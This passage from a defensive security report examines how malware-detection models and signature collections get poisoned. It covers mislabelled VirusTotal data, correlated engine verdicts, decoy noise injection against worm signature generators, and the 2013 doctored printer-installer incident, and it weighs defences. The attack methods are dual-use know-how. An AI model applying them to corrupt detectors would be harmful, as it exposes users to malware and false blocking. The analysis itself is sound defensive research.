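This gives a score of 0.9 with a tenth of the labels wrong and 0.8 with a fifth. Košťál and Jureček used a threshold of 0.871 for an existing model elsewhere in the study. If they kept it for the retrained models, the verdict would change from malicious to benign as the share of wrong labels rose from a tenth to a fifth. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the type dataset still improved with a fifth of the labels wrong. They had more room to improve, since the original model for that dataset missed 72.9% of the modified malware.

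Poisoning barely changed the scores on standard tests. The original family model had an F1 score of 0.9960 on unmodified files, and so did the model that missed 92.8% of modified malware. Even when modified files made up 20% of the training data, F1 never fell below 0.989. A developer who tested only on unmodified files could release the poisoned model without suspecting anything.

The main result comes from the less convincing of the two datasets. Košťál and Jureček's unpoisoned family model caught only 27.5% of the malware from the type dataset, so it had learned to recognise a narrow collection rather than malware in general. The training and test files also came from the same five programs. One of these had sometimes returned the same output for different inputs, so copies of a file could have appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers discovered the repeated outputs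 after the poisoning experiment and expect the effect to be minor. They also didn't check whether the modified files still ran.

A company that trained only on files with clear verdicts would probably have fewer wrong labels than in the worst case. Under the rule that Joyce and colleagues used, modified malware enters the data as benign only if no engine flags it at least a month after its first submission. Košťál and Jureček found that most leading antivirus products resisted the modifications fairly well. But an attacker can look at the verdicts and upload more of the kinds of files that no engine detects.

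### When agreement is one opinion repeated

Requiring several engines to agree protects against wrong labels only if the engines make different mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having 65 VirusTotal engines rescan 14,423 new Windows files every day for over a year. They compared how each pair of engines labelled the same file over time and grouped engines whose label histories were nearly identical.

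Sixteen engines fell into five groups. The largest contained BitDefender, GData, ESET, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and eScan. On average, two engines in this group had almost the same history for 98% of the files. If all six wrongly flagged a harmless program, that would be enough to label it malicious under a threshold of five, even if no other engine flagged it.

Joyce and colleagues guarded against this by counting only products without known business ties to each other. That should account for engines owned by the same company, such as Avast and AVG, or engines that use another company's technology, as ZoneAlarm did with Kaspersky's. But another group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products, and a list of business ties might not have revealed the connection between those three companies.

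Some engines also tended to follow others. Zhu and colleagues counted how often one engine changed its verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. On Windows files, AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit followed many other engines. In a shorter test on Android apps, these four were more often the ones that others followed.

Such patterns don't prove copying. Several engines may use the same outside blacklist and update at different speeds, as Zhu and colleagues point out, or independent analysts may reach the same correct conclusion. For a training set, the reason for the similarity matters less than whether the engines would make the same mistakes. The researchers suggest treating highly similar engines as "redundant votes" and giving them less weight. Because their misses may be correlated, as discussed earlier, six votes from such a group may provide little more evidence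 than one.

Borrowed labels can also be circular. A company can train a model on other engines' verdicts and run it on VirusTotal, where the model's verdicts help label another company's training data. A mistake could then gain support each time another company trains a model on it, even after the engine that first made it has corrected it. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

### Stable labels can be wrong

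Zhu and colleagues recorded about 2.6 million changes of verdict. Roughly two thirds were part of reversals, in which an engine changed its verdict and then changed it back at the next scan. About the same share of all changes coincided with an engine update, but 15% occurred while the engine's version and update date stayed the same, and the researchers could not find a reason for them.

The threshold determines how much these changes affect the final label:

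| Engines required | Files whose label changed during the year |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Requiring a second engine removed most of the instability, so the single-alarm threshold used in fifty papers was a poor choice. A very high threshold was also unstable, because many malicious files had alarm counts near it. *Maat* describes another problem with fixed thresholds, since VirusTotal adds and removes engines. Five alarms are 10% of 50 engines but only about 7% of 70. Still, *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that threshold rules, though simple, could label Android apps accurately.

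To test whether stable labels were also correct, Zhu and colleagues made files whose correct labels they knew. They disguised the code of two harmless programs, a text editor and a small sorting program, with commercial tools that legitimate companies use to prevent copying. About three quarters of the engines raised false alarms on the resulting 80 files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. These engines apparently treated the disguise as evidence of malware.

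With these disguised files in the test, at least 95% of the malicious labels were correct only when the threshold was between about 45 and 55 engines, and those thresholds caught only about half of the malware. Any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well on 156 ordinary harmless programs. The disguised files came from only two programs and the malware from four kinds of ransomware, so the exact thresholds may not apply more widely. But the results suggest that even a large majority of engines can be wrong about harmless software for the same reason.

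Engines on VirusTotal may also behave differently from the products that customers install. Of 36 engines with a desktop version, 25 detected more of the test malware on VirusTotal, while 26 were more precise on the desktop. A model trained on VirusTotal labels may therefore flag more files as malware than the vendors' desktop products do.

All these figures date from 2018 to early 2020, and engines and company ties have changed since. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) revisits the question with a much larger collection, so it is a better starting point for choosing a threshold now.

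### The "VirusTotal Poisoning" case

Attackers may already have tried to poison training data through a shared scanner. The best-known example is in MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *VirusTotal Poisoning*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, classes the case as an incident with an unknown perpetrator.

The security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples to a sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% alike, and they all had the same compilation time. According to the Adversarial Threat Matrix, an earlier form of the catalogue, someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one file into many variants. Several vendors classified the variants as the ransomware family, although most wouldn't run.

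This is reasonable evidence that somebody mass-produced and uploaded modified ransomware, and that antivirus engines labelled broken files as malware. It doesn't establish that the uploader wanted to poison anything, because the uploads could also have come from somebody testing which variants the engines recognised, or from a researcher who didn't clean up afterwards.

The record also includes no example of a model that trained on the files or a detector that became worse. An early version lists the poisoning of machine-learning models as a step in the attack. In a later revision, *added VirusTotal case-study*, the variants poisoned the dataset that such models use. This weaker claim still assumes that the files reached a training set. It also isn't clear that the labels would do harm. Košťál and Jureček found that modified malware with the correct label can strengthen a model, though variants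 that don't run could also teach it something useless.

The early version credits Christiaan Beek of McAfee and gives "None" as its source. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, also has an entry, but it credits McAfee's research team and identifies the case as one from ATLAS. Three databases therefore list the case based on one observation, so their entries are no more independent than the labels of six antivirus engines that repeat one verdict.

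Better-documented cases are hard to find. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) notes that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks marked none of its examples as having happened in real life. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but a successful backdoor would leave the model's ordinary performance intact, and a vendor that found one might not announce it.

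### Checking the sources

ATLAS's advice, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, includes recording where training data came from, checking for altered data and labels, and validating the finished model. It gives no estimate of how much poisoning each measure would stop.

Records of origin help most when an attacker uses few accounts. If a developer caps each submitter at 0.01% of the training files, an attacker needs at least a hundred accounts to supply 1%. But the cap doesn't help against a marker in a popular code library, because the files then come from many honest people. Raff and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which can show that nobody has altered a file since a trusted party signed it, but not that the file was free of markers when it arrived.

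### Waiting for better labels

Delay gives antivirus companies time to correct their mistakes. Zhu and colleagues uploaded two sets of 60 newly disguised ransomware files and rescanned them for about a hundred days. Engines were more accurate by the end, when about 75% of them caught nearly all of one set, but only about 25% did so for the other. Scanning on three consecutive days was enough to identify most brief reversals in engines' verdicts, while waiting for months did little to make individual engines more consistent.

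The drawback is that the model learns about new malware later. This matters less for a combined detector than for a model alone, because signatures can cover new malware in the meantime. The delay does not help against backdoor samples, because their labels were correct from the start.

### Keeping trusted files for testing

A developer can also keep a set of vetted files out of training and test each new model on them. The identical F1 scores in the 2026 study show that testing on ordinary malware isn't enough. The set also needs modified malware with reliable labels, and the results need to be broken down by malware family. Even then, the test will miss a backdoor unless one of the files contains its marker.

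Comparing two models might reveal more. A developer could train one with files from a public source and one without, then examine the malware that only the second detects. If the first model has learned to associate a marker with benign files, malware with that marker should appear in that group. This works only if the developer already has such malware, and the attacker may not have released any yet.

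### Removing suspicious samples

Outlier removal discards training files that look unusual. Severi and colleagues found that it works best against crude poisoned samples and worst against markers that resemble ordinary software. It can also discard rare but legitimate programs, which are the most important training examples for avoiding false alarms.

A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary files has to prevent enough successful attacks to make up for it. Raff and colleagues give a simple model for this. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of files that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the defence costs. If every attack fools the ordinary model, the defended model handles attacks as well as any other file, and all errors cost the same, the defence is worthwhile when

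$$z < A\,p$$

With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of files, the defence is worth using only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. The limit is higher if a missed attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake, and reaches about 8.7 points at ten times the damage. Raff and colleagues developed the model for evasion and use it to argue that most companies don't need specially hardened models, but it also applies to backdoors if $p$ is the share of files that carry the marker.

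Signatures can help clean training data without changing the model. A developer could run public rules over all the files labelled benign and set aside those that match. This would find some of the mislabelled malware, because many rules still match after an attacker adds content. At the 23% detection rate that Ponte and colleagues measured for public rules, the check would reduce poison from 0.5% of the training data to a little under 0.4%. That isn't enough, since Košťál and Jureček saw harm on the family dataset even at 0.1% when at least a fifth of the labels were wrong. The check would also set aside about 1% of the genuinely benign files, and it relies on nobody having tampered with the rules.

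## False signatures and unreliable contributors

People who publish signatures make mistakes, and some may publish bad signatures on purpose. A bad signature can flag harmless software, miss the malware it describes or slow down every scan. Users tend to notice false alarms, because a program they need stops working. A signature that never matches its target can go unnoticed for years, and other analysts may see it and decide they needn't write one. Slow signatures are easier to find, since a defender can time each one before using it.

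A deliberately bad rule can look legitimate. Someone who wanted scanners to block a popular app could name a rule after a new trojan and write it to match a few bytes of the app's code. The rule would be valid YARA with a plausible name, and few readers would recognise the bytes as the app's.

### One alarm or several

If a single match is enough for an alarm, any contributor can block a program on every computer that uses the collection, however good the other rules are. A scanner with a thousand perfect rules and the Base64 rule would still raise the Base64 rule's 1,337 false alarms. Making the learned detector stricter can't bring the total below the number of false alarms the rules raise.

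A vote among contributors limits this damage but also lets them suppress detections. Suppose a file is classed as malware only if at least $k$ contributors flag it, and $h$ contributors would normally flag a certain piece of malware. The malware goes undetected if $h-k+1$ of them withhold their flags. The table shows how many this takes in a group of five.

| Flags required | Contributors needed to block a harmless program | Silent contributors needed to miss malware that all five know | Silent contributors needed to miss malware that three know |
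|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last column is probably closer to reality, because analysts don't all study the same malware. If three flags are required and only three contributors have a rule that detects the malware, any one of them can let it through by deleting their rule. More than a quarter of distinct public rules exist in only one repository, so a vote among repositories would always reject them, yet it would easily pass a bad rule that many repositories had copied.

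A scanner could instead send a file that matches a single signature to the sandbox or an analyst, and block it only after a second, independent match. One dishonest contributor acting alone could then waste computing time but couldn't block a program.

### Planted samples

Even when every contributor is honest, attackers can use samples to make programs that write signatures automatically produce bad rules. Much of the research on this is about worms, which spread across networks by themselves, sometimes faster than analysts can write signatures. The research system Polygraph collected suspicious network messages and looked for byte patterns that they shared but that were rare in normal traffic. This could work even if a worm changed most of its content from copy to copy, because a message usually needs certain bytes to exploit a particular flaw.

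Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious messages were noise, meaning messages that didn't come from the worm's attack. *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) showed that 50% was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures if the attacker designed the noise. The worm sends a harmless decoy with each real message. The decoy shares random content with that one message but lacks the bytes that exploit the flaw. Polygraph groups messages by the patterns that seem least likely to cause false alarms, so it tends to pair each message with its decoy and write a signature for the random content. That signature doesn't match the next copy of the worm, which has different random content.

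The attack depends on getting decoys into the collection of suspicious messages. *Paragraph*, by Newsome, Karp and Song, notes that a defender can prevent this by running a closely monitored server and keeping only the messages that take control of it. It also shows that an attacker can still mislead the signature learner when every message is labeled correctly.

One of Polygraph's methods generates a signature that requires every pattern common to all the samples. If the first copies of a worm contain unnecessary patterns, the signature requires those too, and later copies can evade it by leaving them out. All the samples really are malicious, but the signature is nearly useless until the system has enough of them to identify which patterns the worm needs.

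How much this delay costs depends on how quickly the defender collects samples. Suppose a worm contacts random addresses, the defender monitors $L$ of them, and a signature starts working only after $s$ samples. By then, each address has received about $s/L$ messages on average, so the infected share of vulnerable computers is roughly

$$1-e^{-s/L}$$

Newsome and colleagues simulated a million vulnerable computers and 1,000 monitored addresses. They assumed that without the attack, five samples were enough for a working signature, in which case the worm infected about 0.5% of the computers. (The paper gives this figure as 0.0499% in one place, but its count of 4,990 computers corresponds to about 0.5%.) When the worm included 400 unnecessary patterns and dropped them one at a time, the system needed 400 samples, and the worm infected 33% of the computers. The simulation favoured the defender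 in some ways, since every computer received each new signature instantly. According to the formula, monitoring ten times as many addresses would reduce the 33% to about 4%.

Another of Polygraph's methods scores each pattern and flags a message if the total is high enough. This method resisted the unnecessary patterns because it sets its threshold using harmless traffic, but it was vulnerable to a worm that included patterns from a certain kind of harmless message. Those harmless messages could then score higher than the worm itself, so the defender would have to either block them or miss every copy of the worm. Newsome and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this to get a particular kind of legitimate traffic blocked.

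These experiments used a research system from two decades ago, and newer tools may not have its flaws. But AutoYara relies on the same kind of comparison, so its users should at least test it against samples designed to mislead it.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

A better program could avoid some of these errors, but not all. *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves that an attacker can force any program of this kind to make at least a certain number of mistakes.

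Their theorem assumes that the correct signature consists of $n$ patterns, all of which must be present. For each pattern, the attacker can create enough lookalikes that the program has $r$ equally plausible candidates, so there are $r^n$ possible signatures. The program classifies one sample at a time and gets the correct answer after each one. It can use any method, including one that doesn't write signatures as lists of patterns. The attacker can't change the correct signature along the way.

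Under these conditions, an attacker can force any deterministic program to make at least $n\log_2 r$ mistakes. The attacker keeps choosing samples on which the remaining candidates' answers split about evenly, so each mistake rules out only about half of them. Choosing answers partly at random can lower the minimum average number of mistakes to half of this, but no further.

The minimum is much higher for a program that must avoid one kind of mistake altogether. With three patterns and ten candidates for each, there are 1,000 possible signatures:

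| What the program must avoid | Mistakes an attacker can force | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| Neither kind in particular | $n\log_2 r$ | about 10 |
| All false alarms | $n(r-1)$ misses | 27 |
| All misses | $r^n-1$ false alarms | 999 |

27 and 999 differ because malicious samples are more informative. A malicious sample contains all the correct patterns, so the program can discard every candidate missing from it. A harmless sample that the program wrongly flagged may rule out only one combination.

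The limit is weaker if the malware has little in common with normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues use $d$ for the largest share of the correct patterns that appear together in normal traffic. For programs that add up weighted features, the minimum number of mistakes then falls to $\log_{1/d} r$. For a signature of ten patterns, each with ten candidates, the minimum drops from about 33 mistakes to between three and four if no more than five of the patterns ever appear together in normal traffic. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a program may still make more mistakes.

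The theorem doesn't directly cover rules that a person has reviewed. An analyst can take malware apart and find the code that steals passwords, and so choose between candidate signatures that a pattern-counting program can't tell apart. But an analyst who only compares samples and picks out their shared text has the same information as that program, and an attacker can mislead both. Glancing at a generated rule therefore helps much less than examining the malware.

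Signatures for malware files are also harder to learn than the theorem assumes. A worm must include certain bytes to exploit a particular flaw, but the author of an ordinary trojan can rewrite almost any part of the file, so the correct signature can change before the program has learned it.

### The printer installer

In a similar incident on 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, according to Jia and Batchelder's *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours and concluded that somebody had poisoned its automated systems the day before.

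Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, later told Reuters that somebody had inserted malicious code into a legitimate printer file. Microsoft classed the doctored file as malicious, and its product then quarantined the original too because the two looked so similar. The label on the doctored file may well have been correct, but the sample's other contents caused the damage, as in the study by Newsome and colleagues.

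Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files altered in this way. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, October 2013) described thousands of crafted files and suspicious reports arriving every month. Batchelder and Jia thought the attackers were also probing for weak signatures and exploiting the way vendors share samples.

Avast also found doctored network drivers in several language versions, and AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for around four years. The last wave came in early 2013. AVG's former technology chief said the waves stopped after the company added special filters and improved its engine, but the attacker may simply have given up.

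In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees of the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky had accused the company of secretly doctoring files for years to make rivals' antivirus products raise false alarms. Kaspersky denied it. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and the executives at Microsoft, Avast and AVG who had described the attacks didn't name a culprit.

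Kaspersky said that it had been a victim too. In November 2012, its products wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. In *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, Kaspersky (2015) attributed this to a coordinated attack on the industry that used legitimate software containing malicious code. In its official statement, Kaspersky (2015) added that the leading vendors had met privately in October 2013 to compare incidents and plan a response, but that it was still unclear who was behind the incidents. The evidence that somebody attacked several vendors is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who did it.

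### Twenty harmless files

In 2010, Kaspersky openly ran a test with false alarms, which is separate from the allegations. The test followed an experiment by a German computer magazine, which had created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* describes a larger repeat of the experiment. The company created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files that Kaspersky had falsely detected.

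Kaspersky acknowledged that some of the alarms probably came from other companies' overcautious heuristics (general tests for suspicious features) rather than copying. It didn't say how many scanners flagged the ten unmarked files. That count should have settled the question, because a scanner that relied on its own heuristics would have had no reason to prefer the marked files. The number 14 is also a maximum. ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) reports that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files, so those vendors weren't automatically copying every Kaspersky verdict.

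The company blamed the way magazines tested antivirus products. A tester with a million unchecked samples would often treat a file as malware because several scanners flagged it, so a product that correctly ignored a harmless file lost points. Copying a rival's mistake could improve a product's score. Kaspersky admitted that other scanners' results had influenced some of its own detections. ESET had criticised the test but agreed about the underlying problem. In Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, an analyst from each company argued for tests that use fewer, properly checked samples.

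The chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor of Kaspersky, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half did a week later, although Dr.Web's own product never had. This is consistent with vendors copying each other's detections, but the modifications could also have triggered heuristics. The only source is an interview with the chief executive, who was criticising his competitors.

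Despite these gaps, the growth in the number of alarms is hard to explain without some copying. Such copying means that a false signature from one respected vendor can spread to users who never installed that vendor's product. If researchers then use the verdicts as training labels, the mistake can also reach new models.

### Weighting contributors by their record

Equal votes waste information about who is usually right. A scanner could instead weight each contributor by past performance. Suppose a contributor flags a share $d$ of malware and a share $f$ of benign files. When that contributor flags a new file, the log-odds that it is malicious, meaning the logarithm of the probability that it is malicious divided by the probability that it is benign, rise by

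$$\ln\frac{d}{f}$$

If a contributor flags 80% of malware and 5% of benign files, their flag adds $\ln(0.80/0.05)=2.77$ to the log-odds that a file is malicious. If the same contributor looks at a file and doesn't flag it, the log-odds change by $\ln(0.20/0.95)=-1.56$. A contributor who flags malware and benign files equally often doesn't change the log-odds either way.

The starting log-odds also matter. They are −5.88 if 0.28% of files are malicious, as in the first section's example. The next table adds flags from contributors who all have the same record and make independent mistakes, and ignores everyone who didn't flag the file.

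| Flags | Added to the log-odds | Probability that the file is malicious |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.77 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.55 | 42% |
| 3 | 8.32 | 92% |
| 5 | 13.86 | 99.97% |

With one flag from a fairly good contributor, the file has a 4.3% probability of being malicious. Five independent flags would raise this to 99.97%. If four of the five contributors copy the other, their flags add no information and the probability stays at 4.3%, but a scanner that treats the flags as independent still calculates 99.97%.

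To correct for this, the scanner needs to know how often one contributor flags a file that another has already flagged. Take two contributors with the record above, and suppose that the second copies the first half of the time and otherwise decides independently. After the first has flagged a file, the second also flags it 90% of the time if it is malicious and 52.5% of the time if it is benign. The second flag therefore adds

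$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.525}=0.54$$

instead of 2.77. For a contributor who always copies, both percentages are 100 and the flag adds zero.

Another approach uses no weights and looks up how often files with the same exact combination of verdicts have turned out to be malicious. Copying then does no harm, because a group that always votes together affects the result no more than one member would. But 20 contributors can produce more than a million combinations, and many of them will not appear in past data.

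Both corrections rely on past behaviour, which attackers can fake. An attacker could open many accounts, flag well-known malware correctly for months, and then use all the accounts to flag one harmless program. If the accounts had covered different files until then, the scanner would have little reason to treat them as copies. In *Protecting the Protector*, a talk on Microsoft's antivirus models, Parikh (2018) mentions artificial traffic designed to build up a digital certificate's reputation quickly. That attack targeted the reputation of software rather than rule authors, but attackers would try the same tactic on an automatic score for authors.

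A new contributor who has flagged 80 of 100 malicious files and none of 100 benign ones has an $f$ of zero and therefore an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary flagged file and one imaginary unflagged file to each group lowers the weight to $\ln 81$, or about 4.4. A scanner could also cap everyone's weight, for example at 3. With the starting point above, it would then consider a file more likely malicious than not only if at least two contributors flagged it, however good their records were.

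A system could also judge contributions by their content and their author's profile. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) tests this approach on Reddit posts about security. Graduate students who specialised in the subject judged whether 2,000 posts were credible, but they agreed well enough on only 1,206. The resulting model was right 71.5% of the time and accepted about 26% of the posts that weren't credible. Signs of credibility included an active account, a longer post and links to well-known sites, all of which a patient attacker could supply. Rules are easier to judge than posts because a defender can run them on files whose labels are known.

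### Reading thousands of rules

The people who run a scanner can also read the rules before using them. Training data is harder to check, because a backdoor can be spread across many harmless files. A bad rule is a few lines of text in one place, and deleting it removes its effect immediately, without retraining a model.

But a large public collection is too much for a small team. If a review takes ten minutes, which is an invented but fairly optimistic figure, and a reviewer works 1,700 hours a year, the workload is as follows:

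| Collection | Rules | Review time |
|---|---:|---:|
| All distinct public rules | 94,400 | about 9 years |
| Rules in at least three repositories | 14,595 | about 17 months |
| Rules in SLIFER | about 2,700 | about 3 months |
| Rules in OBELISK | 236 | about 1 week |

A vendor could review any of these except perhaps the largest. A volunteer or a small company could realistically review only the smallest and would have to trust someone else's selection for the rest.

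A reviewer can also find only some mistakes in ten minutes. Reading a rule can show that it consists of a file-size limit, that its condition accepts any one of several common phrases, or that it examines the wrong network service. But if the rule matches a string of 16 bytes, its text doesn't show whether they are core code from a new trojan or part of a library in thousands of legitimate programs. The reviewer has to search for the string in a collection of benign files, and when a rule is deliberately false, this search matters more than reading the rule.

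It therefore makes sense for software to test every rule and for people to review only those that could do the most damage, such as rules from new authors or rules that match many files. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues similarly recommend that tools run rules on real files and automatically reject slow and noisy rules. They also advise defenders to assume a public rule is outdated until they have evidence otherwise.

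### Testing on benign files

No test can include every harmless program, as AV-Comparatives (2011), an organisation that tests antivirus products, says of its own false-alarm tests. It compares products on an independent set of clean files. A product with 50 false alarms on that set is probably worse than one with 10, but neither number is the product's worldwide total. Dr.Web's chief executive likewise told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had false alarms because it couldn't collect all the clean files in the world.

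A rule of thumb from statistics shows what a clean result is worth. If a rule flags none of $N$ randomly chosen benign files, we can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below

$$\frac{3}{N}$$

For the 2.3 million benign files in Alibaba Cloud's system, the limit is about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, the rule would flag almost 900 of the 686.5 million different files reported in one month by the antivirus devices that van Liebergen and colleagues studied.

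Most of the 900 would be obscure, but one could be a printer installer on hundreds of thousands of computers. A benign collection should therefore start with the most widely used programs, including old and other-language versions, rather than a random sample. If a new malicious sample is almost identical to a popular harmless program, as with the doctored files of 2013, the defender should also make sure that any signature written for it matches only the part that differs.

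### Signed authorship

Cryptographic signatures can protect rules as well as training files from tampering. They stop strangers from publishing under a trusted name, and they make reliability weights more meaningful because each track record belongs to one key. They would also show where a copied rule came from, so a defender could check the original for corrections.

Signed rules still need the same tests as unsigned ones, because an honest author can sign a bad rule and a thief who obtains the key can sign a malicious one. Khurana and colleagues mention a comparable case, in which somebody hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The message came from a trusted account, and the Dow Jones index fell 145 points within two minutes. Somebody who stole a key from one of the ten most widely copied YARA authors could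 likewise do a lot of damage before anyone doubted the rules signed with it.

### Staged release

A vendor can limit the damage from a bad rule by sending it to a small share of computers first. If Microsoft had sent its false signatures to a random 1% of customers and stopped there, the signatures would have affected thousands of people instead of hundreds of thousands. This is an untested estimate based on simple arithmetic.

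The first group of computers to receive a rule has to be large enough for a mistake to show up. Suppose a rule wrongly flags a program found on one in 10,000 computers. A trial on 1,000 randomly chosen computers has only about a 10% chance of including at least one with the program, while a trial on 100,000 would include about ten. Small organisations can't run a trial of this size, so they depend on their suppliers to do it.

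During the trial, other customers don't have the new signature, which could cause serious harm if the malware spreads quickly. A vendor could reduce this harm by sending the signature to everyone in a silent mode that reports matches but doesn't block anything. The vendor would learn about false alarms from all its customers without blocking their legitimate software, but the malware would also keep running until the vendor switched on blocking.

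### Rapid withdrawal

Microsoft's case also shows that a correction can take hours even at a company with plenty of staff. Batchelder told Reuters that he took about six hours to work out why the product was flagging the printer code, and that the whole correction took up to eight. If those hours overlapped, diagnosis took most of the time. Disabling the responsible rule before the investigation ends could therefore stop the false alarms much sooner, but the scanner must record which rule caused each alarm, and someone must have the authority to disable it.

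Withdrawing a false rule removes it only from scanners still connected to its source, so copies in other repositories remain. Other vendors may also have copied the rule's verdict, and their detections would persist after the rule was withdrawn.

A malware author could exploit a quick withdrawal process by sending many false complaints about a working rule, in the hope that the vendor removes it. To protect users from false alarms without losing the detection entirely, the vendor can move a disputed rule to silent mode, where it can still send matching files to the sandbox. The vendor can then examine the matched files and decide whether to restore the rule.
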